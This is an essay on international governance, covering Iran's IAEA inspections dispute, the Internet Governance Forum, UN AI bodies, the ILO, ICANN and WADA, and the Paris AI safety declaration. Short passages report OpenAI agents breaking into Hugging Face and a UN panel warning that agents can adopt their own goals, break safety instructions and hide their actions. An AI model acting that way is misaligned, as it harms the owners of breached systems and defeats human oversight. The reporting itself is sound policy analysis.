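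In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began to exceed the limits. In 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified.

#### The June 2025 finding

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in "non-compliance", by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, Reuters reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The finding concerned traces of uranium at several places Iran had never declared, and its failure since 2019 to explain them fully, rather than its known enrichment plants. Inspectors had eventually detected the traces but could not make Iran account for them.

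Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and Iranian officials accused it of helping to justify the attack. A second war began in February 2026.

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. The agency says it believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, but nobody outside Iran can confirm this. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on the day of the Board's finding and has never let inspectors enter, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned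 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

#### Who is to blame for the lack of access

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming his country reverses cause and effect and punishes the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), which reports from the Iranian side. He has also said that strikes made safe access "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian says Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

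Western governments reply that the duty to accept inspection does not depend on a new deal. The Board took the same view in June 2026, stressing in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) that Iran cannot suspend its agreement on its own. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the November Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany cited the director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that no technical obstacle remained and that his inspectors were ready.

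The Western position is legally stronger. Damage to buildings may explain why inspectors cannot enter a particular tunnel, but not why Iran has not reported how much uranium survived. Iran does have a practical reason for silence, since reporting where the uranium is could also identify targets. Inspection depends on states believing that openness will not make them less safe, and two of the governments that demand openness from Iran or support that demand have bombed its nuclear sites.

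#### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

UN sanctions returned before the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Under the 2015 deal's "snapback" procedure, if a party to the deal complained that Iran was in serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto can normally block sanctions, but under this procedure it could only block the vote to keep them lifted.

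Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025. Four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted and nine voted against, according to a United Nations meeting record, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China had accepted the procedure in 2015, when all five permanent members wanted the deal, but they would be very unlikely to accept it for Iran today. Russia now says that the return of the sanctions was illegal and that the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue ended in October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

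The Board followed the normal route a year later. On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding, it voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The panel had never operated, because the Council had never approved its members. AP reported that the sanctions, including a freeze on Iranian assets abroad and a ban on arms deals, remained in force, but governments that want to ignore them now face less scrutiny.

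The Council discussed the Board's report in October over Russian and Chinese objections, as Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) recounts. New UN measures are unlikely while Russia and China oppose them. The inspectors have not returned despite the sanctions already in force.

#### The position in December 2026

In the quarter before the November Board meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which was undamaged. It also runs on Russian fuel, so Iran has a commercial reason to keep it under safeguards. Iran's enrichment plants depend far less on foreign suppliers.

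On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also said Iran would rebuild its damaged installations with its own expertise. If it can, the agency has little technical help left to offer in exchange for access.

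## What the Internet Governance Forum does and what it may not do

The Tunis Agenda of the 2005 World Summit on the Information Society gives the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) a mandate of twelve tasks but no authority over anyone. The forum has no inspectors, and its participants do not commit to carrying out anything they discuss.

### The founding text

Most of the IGF's tasks under paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda are forms of discussion. The IGF is meant to debate public policy about the internet, connect international bodies whose work overlaps, spread good practice and publish its proceedings. It is also meant to advise on making the internet cheaper and more widely available in developing countries, and to help those countries build expertise.

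The forum may go further by drawing attention to new issues and may, "where appropriate, make recommendations". It is also supposed to "promote and assess" adherence to the principles of the World Summit on the Information Society in internet governance, which sounds close to supervision. But the summit did not say who would do the assessing or how participants would agree on a recommendation. A vote would make little sense because anyone can attend, so the result would depend on who turned up. In practice the IGF publishes summaries of its discussions instead.

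Paragraph 73 calls for a "lightweight and decentralized structure", and paragraph 78 calls on the UN Secretary-General to invite participants and set up a small support office. Paragraph 77 rules out oversight and bars the IGF from replacing any existing organisation or taking part in the internet's day-to-day or technical operation. It describes the forum as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". For example, if a web-address registration company wrongly shuts down a newspaper's site, the IGF can hold a session about it but cannot order the company to restore the site.

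BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda’s paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide* argues that these limits were part of the original design and protect the forum's openness. That is plausible, because governments would have been unlikely to accept a forum open to any company or campaign group if its decisions could bind them.

### The dispute over names and numbers

In 2005 ICANN, a private non-profit organisation in California, kept the master list of internet domains, such as .com and .ke, and distributed the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other. It did this under a contract with the US government, which also had to approve changes to the list. Many governments objected that one country had a veto over something they all depended on. China, Iran and Brazil were among those that wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. The United States, most internet companies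 and many engineers replied that the existing arrangements worked and feared that governments would use control of the list for censorship.

In July 2005 a UN working group put forward four options, including a council of governments that would take over the American role, and separately proposed a discussion forum. Negotiators left the choice between these ideas until very late. According to the World Summit on the Information Society's record of the talks, a committee under Masood Khan of Pakistan met seven times in the three days before the summit opened on 16 November. Nine delegations and regional groups had submitted proposals for a single section of the text.

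The United States got most of what it wanted. JURIST's *Tunis Commitment* (2005), a legal news note, described the outcome as "effectively leaving" ICANN in charge. The other side got a statement that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance, and a promise of "enhanced cooperation". Under that process, governments would develop public policy on an equal footing but stay out of technical operations. The other side also got the IGF, where it could at least raise the subject every year, because one of the forum's twelve tasks is to discuss "critical Internet resources", which include names and numbers.

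Enhanced cooperation was supposed to start by March 2006, before the first IGF, but governments never agreed on what it meant. A second UN working group on it ended in 2018 without agreeing on any recommendations. The promise to create the forum was easier to keep because holding a meeting did not require anyone to give up power.

### From a proposal to a published message

Suppose a campaign group in Kenya wants officials to discuss internet shutdowns, in which a government cuts off access, often around an election. Early in the year, the campaigners can answer an open call for views on the most pressing issues, and the IGF's advisory group uses the answers to choose themes. They can then propose a session, usually with speakers from several regions and sectors, and the advisory group decides which proposals to accept. The campaigners can also apply for a booth at the meeting or host a "remote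 hub", where people gather to follow it online.

If the proposal is accepted, the session is one of about 250 at the meeting. A telecoms official may have to answer questions from people whose connections her ministry cut off, but nobody votes at the end. The session's organisers write a report, and the secretariat condenses the main points from all the sessions into the meeting's "messages". Governments do not negotiate these line by line, so the messages can be franker than a UN resolution, but no government has committed itself to them.

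Some work continues between annual meetings. "Best practice forums" collect examples of what has worked, "policy networks" examine broader questions, and "dynamic coalitions" are standing groups of people who share an interest. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums also organise themselves, and the UN General Assembly counted them in a majority of UN member states. For the Kenyan group, the national forum may be more useful than the global one, because the officials who can prevent a shutdown in Kenya are more likely to attend it.

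For the IGF's first twenty years, no one in particular was supposed to act on its conclusions. Participants were meant to take home what they had learned. In December 2025 the General Assembly asked the forum to report its outcomes to the relevant UN bodies and asked those bodies to take them into account. The bodies do not have to reply, and the request does not cover national regulators or companies, which make most of the decisions participants discuss.

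### How much influence it has

Over 9,000 people from more than 165 countries took part in the 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Summary Report* (2025). That is far more countries than belong to the FSB and its regional groups combined. But the total includes people who only joined online, and it does not measure what participants did afterwards.

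The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of campaign groups, published a more searching assessment in December 2026, in a blog post titled *The Internet Governance Forum*. The post's author wrote the report of a UN review of the forum in 2022 and has attended nearly all the global meetings. According to the post, government participants come very largely from departments that deal with the internet, and much less from those responsible for the economy, employment or welfare. Firms that supply the internet are well represented, unlike those that merely depend on it, so a session on the security of online banking may have many network engineers but few bankers.

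The post also asks how much the IGF influences the US administration, the governments of India and China, or the boardrooms of companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic, but doesn't answer. It proposes a comprehensive review that would put such questions to people outside the IGF community, and calls the failure to begin one a missed opportunity. The criticism comes from someone who wants the forum to succeed, so it is probably not too harsh.

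Decisions are hard to trace to the IGF. The General Assembly named the outcomes of the Norway meeting among the material for its December 2025 resolution, but that resolution was partly about the IGF's own future. A better candidate is the guide to internet users' rights that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, adopted in 2014. It covers much of the same material as a charter that one of the IGF's dynamic coalitions had published a few years earlier. But the Council had been working on human rights for decades and might have written the guide without the forum. Such influence is difficult to prove because officials who change their minds after a session rarely record where they got the idea.

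### Attempts to strengthen it

A UN working group recommended improvements to the IGF in 2012, and the forum's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit* (2025) says these have guided its work since then. In 2022 the Secretary-General added a 15-member Leadership Panel to raise the forum's profile and carry its messages to senior decision-makers. Its first chair was Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and the vice-chair was Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel can reach decision-makers whom a small secretariat can't, but its members have no more authority over governments than other participants do.

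The UN General Assembly renewed the IGF's mandate in 2010 and 2015. The largest change came on 17 December 2025, when the Assembly's twenty-year review of the summit made the IGF permanent, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs "on a stable and sustainable basis with appropriate staffing and resources".

The final text's wording on funding is weaker than it looks. In July 2025 the EU (2025) had suggested a permanent mandate funded from the UN's regular budget, but the final text refers only to "United Nations budgetary procedures". It invites the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund the forum sustainably by the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026. The Association for Progressive Communications still described the forum's resources as limited that December.

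The review gave the IGF no new powers but asked it to establish a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". This could attract more senior officials, who may prefer to talk to each other. It could also leave companies and campaigners listening rather than contributing, depending on how the organisers run it.

The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, but several delegations had significant reservations, and the meeting revealed disagreements over governance models and sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*. Twenty years after Tunis, governments had agreed to keep the forum without settling the argument that led to it. Some participants see the IGF as a community with a shared vision of a good internet, but a permanent UN forum has to include every member state, even those that censor the internet. The Association for Progressive Communications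 thinks permanence will sharpen this tension.

The first meeting since the review will take place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, with the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026* page forecasts more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries. These figures are the same as for 2025, so they may simply have been copied. *APC at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2026* (2026), from the campaign group the Association for Progressive Communications, calls the event one of the few places where people with opposing views can openly discuss shutdowns, censorship and the lack of corporate accountability.

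### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN now has a separate forum for AI and a panel of scientists to inform it. Governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the UN General Assembly created them in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Neither may deal with military AI.

| | IGF | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Scientific Panel on AI |
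|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who registers | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" | 40 experts |
| Who chooses the topics | An advisory group from all sectors | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country | The panel, within its mandate |
| Time together | About five days a year | Up to two days a year | Work throughout the year |
| What it publishes | Messages and session reports | A co-chairs' summary | An annual report and shorter briefs |
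| How long it lasts | Permanent | Meetings fixed for 2026 and 2027 | Members serve until February 2029 |

Of the three bodies, the IGF is the one the Dialogue most resembles. Companies, researchers and campaigners attend the same meetings as governments, and the chairs then publish a non-binding summary. The Dialogue's seven suggested subjects include safety, human rights, open-source models and the gap in skills and computing power between rich and poor countries.

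Governments have a larger part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance than they do at the IGF. The General Assembly's president appoints the co-chairs, and ministers get their own high-level segment. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Other participants can contribute to these but do not negotiate them. The understandings will not be binding and may be vague, but the IGF has never had to produce any text that governments agreed on.

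The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 of the UN's 193 member states attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, a modest delegation for the country with about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

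The organisers had spent six months consulting and received over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. A body made up only of governments might therefore have chosen a different agenda, which is some evidence that an open forum is useful.

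The co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so they need more investment and cooperation.
- Everyone should consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
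- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could accept all four without changing a single law, and none of them requires an AI company to do anything.

Tanner and colleagues report that at a private discussion later that month, some specialists called the meeting the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity as other routes to cooperation close. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. During a review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens that September, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue.

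### The Scientific Panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has much less in common with the IGF. It is a closed group of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research for governments. The Secretary-General drew up the list of members after an open call. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

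The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Newsday reported that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The panel still started work, but American opposition may make American officials less willing to use its findings.

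The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a closer precedent for the UN's AI panel than the IGF is, but governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summary. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the two panels in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries had wanted governments to have some link to the AI panel, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. As a result, the AI panel is faster and more independent. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, while the AI panel first met in March 2026 and published a report on 1 July. But governments may feel less bound by findings they did not approve. Oweke also doubts that the panel can be fully independent of industry, since four of its members work mainly for large American technology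 companies.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mainly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, formerly of the IGF's Leadership Panel, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the science. The panel's mandate also requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

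In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, a term UN diplomats normally use for threats to peace.

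The brief came out about two months after the break-in, as an "advance unedited version", in time for world leaders' annual meeting at the UN. Oweke pointed out in June that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so governments should probably give this one less weight. The panel has to work from existing research and whatever companies choose to disclose. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand records. If OpenAI had refused to answer its questions, the panel could only have reported the refusal.

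## Why multi-stakeholder bodies seldom gain binding authority

Many international bodies give companies, engineers or campaigners a say, but very few of those bodies can impose legal duties on anyone. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an extreme case because it makes no rules at all. There are five common explanations:

- Law: only states can make treaties or use force, so a body that includes others has no legal power of its own.
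- Politics: governments want to keep binding power for themselves and disagree about which of them should hold it.
- Consent: companies that have to agree to a rule can weaken it until it costs them little.
- Representation: nobody has settled who may speak for users or civil society, so governments can dismiss decisions that those groups helped to make.
- Design: governments accepted many of these bodies only because they could not bind anyone.

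The explanations overlap, but they suggest different remedies. If the obstacle is legal, a treaty would remove it. If the obstacle is the need for companies' consent, a new body should let companies speak but not vote.

### Governments that could not agree

The need for a treaty only partly explains why multi-stakeholder bodies seldom gain binding authority. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, proposed a five-part system for governing AI and concluded that only the part with enforcement powers would need a treaty. But a private body can also write rules that become binding when a state adopts them. The International Accounting Standards Board is a private organisation in London, and since 2005 EU law has required listed companies to use its standards for their group accounts. It is harder to explain why governments seldom give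 outside bodies' rules legal force in this way.

The UN's talks on "enhanced cooperation", the equal role in internet policy that the Tunis Agenda promised governments, suggest that the obstacle is political. A first working group failed to agree on recommendations in 2013 and 2014. The second group had 22 member states and 20 other members, including companies, campaigners and engineers, according to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018). It met five times in Geneva between September 2016 and January 2018. Members disagreed on whether enhanced cooperation needed a new institution, possibly one for governments alone. At the last meeting they still disagreed about the purpose and scope of the process, and they decided to make no recommendations.

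A group made up only of governments would probably have had the same quarrel as the mixed group. When the UN General Assembly asked for the second group in 2015, it had already noted "the divergent views held by Member States".

Governments argued over this among themselves at the World Conference on International Telecommunications in Dubai in December 2012. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had called the conference to update its 1988 rules on international telephone and data traffic. Delegates from 151 states attended, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Only states could vote, and the conference produced a treaty.

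Delegates argued mainly about whether the new rules should extend to the internet. At about 1.30 one morning, the chair took "the temperature" of the room and declared a non-binding resolution on the internet adopted, according to the campaign group Access Now's *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013). The ITU normally decides by consensus, so several delegations were furious. Iran then called for a vote on amending the treaty's preamble to give states a right of access to telecommunications. The amendment passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions, according to *WCIT* (2012) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. Access Now linked the wording to an earlier Cuban proposal directed at American sanctions.

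Eighty-nine states signed the treaty and 55 did not. Ermert (2012) reported in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* that the states that refused included the United States, Japan and much of Europe, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. She counted 144 delegations entitled to sign, while Access Now, citing the ITU, put the number at 154. The treaty came into force in January 2015, according to the ITU, but states that stayed out could keep the 1988 rules.

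The conference had a clear majority and the legal power that multi-stakeholder bodies lack, but it could not bind the states that objected. The treaty was not especially drastic. The word "internet" does not appear in its main text, and EDRi doubted that it would make much practical difference. The objectors worried about who would make future rules. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, said that internet policy should be set "by citizens, communities, and broader society" rather than by member states (SiliconANGLE, 2012). This principle also suited the United States, which was home to most of the largest internet companies.

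### Companies that weaken rules and campaigners nobody elected

Some evidence supports the consent explanation. Wallach and colleagues describe the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group, as mainly controlled by leading AI companies, and say it has done little beyond expressing support for international governance. But they say the Global Partnership on AI, which they think served the interests of the G7 governments, has also done little more than that. If a body led by governments did no better, corporate control cannot be the whole explanation.

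Gavi, a partnership that funds vaccines for poorer countries, gives vaccine makers seats on its board. Canales and colleagues report criticism that it has favoured new and expensive vaccines over wider access to cheaper ones. That is the kind of bias the consent explanation predicts, although it concerns Gavi's spending rather than its rule-making. Governments also weaken rules they have to agree to. At the Financial Stability Board (FSB), for example, banks from emerging markets got years of extra time to meet the standard on loss-absorbing capacity.

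Multi-stakeholder bodies also have difficulty representing the people they affect. Civil society has a permanent seat on Gavi's board, but the people who receive the vaccines have no direct say. In 2000 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, let internet users elect five of its directors online. About 34,000 people voted, out of several hundred million then online, and ICANN soon gave up direct elections.

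Yet governments do not apply this test to each other. A dictator's signature on a treaty counts as much as an elected president's. Doubts about who speaks for users are a good argument against sharing power, but probably not governments' main reason for refusing.

The design explanation fits the IGF well, since the forum gained no new powers even when governments made it permanent. But the design came out of a political bargain, so this is largely the political explanation applied to a later period. It adds that weak powers are hard to strengthen because some participants joined on the understanding that nothing would bind them.

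### ICANN: power over a list

ICANN does bind companies, through contracts. A company that wants to run a domain such as .org, or to sell names in it under ICANN's accreditation, must sign an agreement and pass some of the terms on to its customers. Since 1999, anyone who registers a .com name has had to accept arbitration if a trademark owner claims the name. A registrant who has never heard of ICANN can lose a web address this way, unless a court intervenes.

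These contracts have force because ICANN coordinates the master list of domains, and a domain missing from the list is practically unreachable. The companies also help write the rules. They promise to follow policies that ICANN adopts later, but only on agreed subjects, which exclude their prices. ICANN has much less power over the managers of country domains such as .de, many of whom have no comparable contract.

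The US government supervised part of this work until 2016. In March 2014 it offered to step back if the internet community could design a replacement, but said it would not accept one led by governments. Its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, after a judge refused a request from four American states to stop the change. The political explanation can still explain why a government gave up power here, because it did so only on condition that no rival government could take its place.

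ICANN still has to obey national law. Its contracts used to require companies to publish the names and addresses of people who registered domains. When the EU's new privacy law took effect in May 2018, ICANN had to let the companies hide much of this information. In 2020, ICANN blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm, after California's attorney general urged it to.

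Bayer proposes a similar bottleneck for AI in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*. States, companies, researchers and civil society would jointly run a register of the interfaces through which customers' software uses powerful models. A developer that broke the organisation's principles could lose its registration or its access keys. Bayer also suggests an internet domain, .aiapi, for licensed interfaces.

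The register's weakness is that a developer can offer its model from any ordinary web address. Losing an .aiapi name would do the developer little harm unless governments or large customers refused to use unregistered models. Bayer acknowledges that developers could avoid the register by using unregistered interfaces or closed systems. The register would also miss models that a company runs internally, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

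### The Internet Engineering Task Force: standards that networks need

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. It has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists. An engineer posts a draft, and a working group discusses it. The group's chair then judges whether there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree. After a wider review, a steering group of experienced engineers decides whether to approve the standard.

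Network operators adopt IETF standards voluntarily, because equipment that doesn't follow them may be unable to communicate with everyone else's. Voluntary adoption works without courts or inspectors, but only when going without the standard has serious drawbacks.

The slow spread of IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, shows how much that condition matters. The older system allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the IETF published its replacement in the 1990s. But operators were able to put off the change by having many devices share one old address. More than 25 years later, only about half of Google's users reach it over IPv6.

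Most AI safety rules lack even this support. A chatbot can answer questions just as well if its developer skipped a safety test. Technical standards for connecting AI systems may spread as internet standards did, but a costly safety standard would need something else to make developers comply.

### The International Labour Organization: votes for employers and workers

The strongest counterexample is the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference. Delegates vote individually, so a workers' delegate can oppose her own government. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments cannot pass one alone, but governments and workers together can pass one that employers oppose.

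A convention binds only the states that ratify it. Governments must put each new convention before their parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, but that authority can decline to act. States that ratify must report on how they apply the convention. Independent experts examine the reports, and a committee of governments, employers and workers discusses the most serious cases. Employers and workers help write and supervise these conventions, but the legal force comes from ratification by states.

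The ILO also has a workable way to choose representatives. A government must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, where these exist. Disputes began early, and the first advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, in 1922, was about who should represent Dutch workers. The method depends on unions and employers' associations having members to count. People who use AI, or who lose work because of it, have no equivalent organisation, although unions could speak for some of them.

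Employers have sometimes weakened the ILO's system without being able to control it. A 1996 convention on home work passed although most employers abstained, but few states have ratified it, while every ILO member has ratified the 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour, which employers supported. Governments may have had their own reasons for avoiding the home-work convention. In 2012 employers objected to the view of the ILO's experts that one of its conventions protects the right to strike, and the dispute prevented the conference committee from examining any individual countries that year.

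Governments accepted this unusual arrangement after the First World War, when many feared revolution and wanted the support of moderate unions. They also worried that a country that improved working conditions alone would lose trade to its competitors. AI developers and their governments have a similar worry about safety rules, but no organised group today has the power that unions had in 1919.

### The World Anti-Doping Agency: contracts and a treaty

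The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private foundation under Swiss law. Sports organisations and governments set it up in 1999, after a doping scandal at the previous year's Tour de France, and they share its funding equally. Its World Anti-Doping Code reaches athletes through a chain of agreements:

1. The International Olympic Committee requires sports federations to follow the Code if they want a place in the Games.
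2. International federations require their national members to follow it.
3. Athletes accept the rules when they join a federation or enter a competition.
4. An athlete or organisation can appeal against a penalty to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, whose decisions national courts can enforce.

Governments could not easily bind themselves to a private foundation's code, so they negotiated a treaty through UNESCO. They adopted it in 2005, and more than 190 states have since joined. States promise to support the Code's principles, for example by restricting the supply of banned drugs, but the Code is not an integral part of the treaty.

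The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can penalise a powerful country. In 2019 it imposed four years of sanctions on Russia for manipulating laboratory data. The Court of Arbitration for Sport halved the period, and many Russian athletes still competed, but without their flag or anthem. WADA has less power over organisations that do not need the Olympics. The main North American professional leagues, such as the National Football League, run their own drug programmes and have not signed the World Anti-Doping Code. Governments can also put financial pressure on WADA. In January 2025 the United States withheld about $3.6 million from the agency over its handling of positive tests by Chinese swimmers.

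| Body | Who helps to write the rules | Why others follow them | Where the force runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Domain companies, other businesses and non-commercial groups | They need a contract to run or sell many kinds of domain | Most country domains, and subjects outside the contracts |
| IETF | Any engineer who takes part | Their equipment has to work with other networks | Standards that operators can do without |
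| ILO | Governments, employers and workers | Ratified conventions bind states | States that do not ratify |
| WADA | Sports organisations and governments | Athletes and federations want to compete in the Games | Leagues that do not need the Games |

ICANN and WADA can enforce their rules by denying people something they want, IETF standards gain force from the need to connect, and the ILO relies on states to ratify its rules. In all four cases, the force comes from something other than open membership. Companies helped make the rules at ICANN and the ILO, and binding rules were still possible. The need for consent can therefore narrow a rule, but politics better explains why governments so seldom make these bodies' rules binding.

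### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which governments and AI companies signed a declaration on the safety of frontier AI. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

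The list was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and said that more could join. The two versions also differ in substance, as only the Dutch one lists verification (outside checks that signatories keep their promises) among the areas where participants agreed on the need for urgent results.

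The table sets out the main commitments and what could give each one legal or practical force.

| Commitment | Who made it | What would make it enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers and developers | A regulator that requires developers to use it |
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format | All signatories | A legal duty to publish, with penalties for omissions |
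| Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All signatories | Specific standards, and an authority that can investigate and fine |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and support independent evaluation where appropriate | Developers | A legal right of access for qualified evaluators |
| Be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use | Developers | Regular tests in front of an outside examiner |
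| Share timely information on serious incidents | Governments and developers | A common definition, a deadline and an authority that receives reports |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Laws that punish retaliation |

The wording partly supports the consent explanation. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could argue that it need not change anything. The promise to install shutdown mechanisms is firmer, but most companies would want to be able to switch off their own models anyway. Governments were also cautious, recognising only a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

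*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration has no means of enforcement. The article also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, did not sign either.

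National law could make up for part of this. The EU's AI Act already requires developers that offer the most capable models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents, and it applies to Google and Meta whether or not they sign commitments in Paris. Governments could also write the commitments into their contracts for AI services. This would resemble WADA's method, but it would work only if the contracts were valuable enough for developers to accept the terms.

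Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would bring in the United States and China, but it would also return the question to governments that disagree about international rules. Digital Watch reported that in December 2025 the United States dissociated itself from several provisions of the UN's review of internet policy.

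### The case for a distributed network

Some advocates of multi-stakeholder governance think a new central authority would be a mistake. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway led a call for mandatory testing and an international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about the institution.

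He argues that the internet grew without a single governing body. The IETF wrote standards, regional registries distributed addresses, and ICANN coordinated names. Security developed similarly. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, a coordination centre opened in the United States. Other countries, companies and universities created their own response teams, and the centre did not become a world authority. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect the teams.

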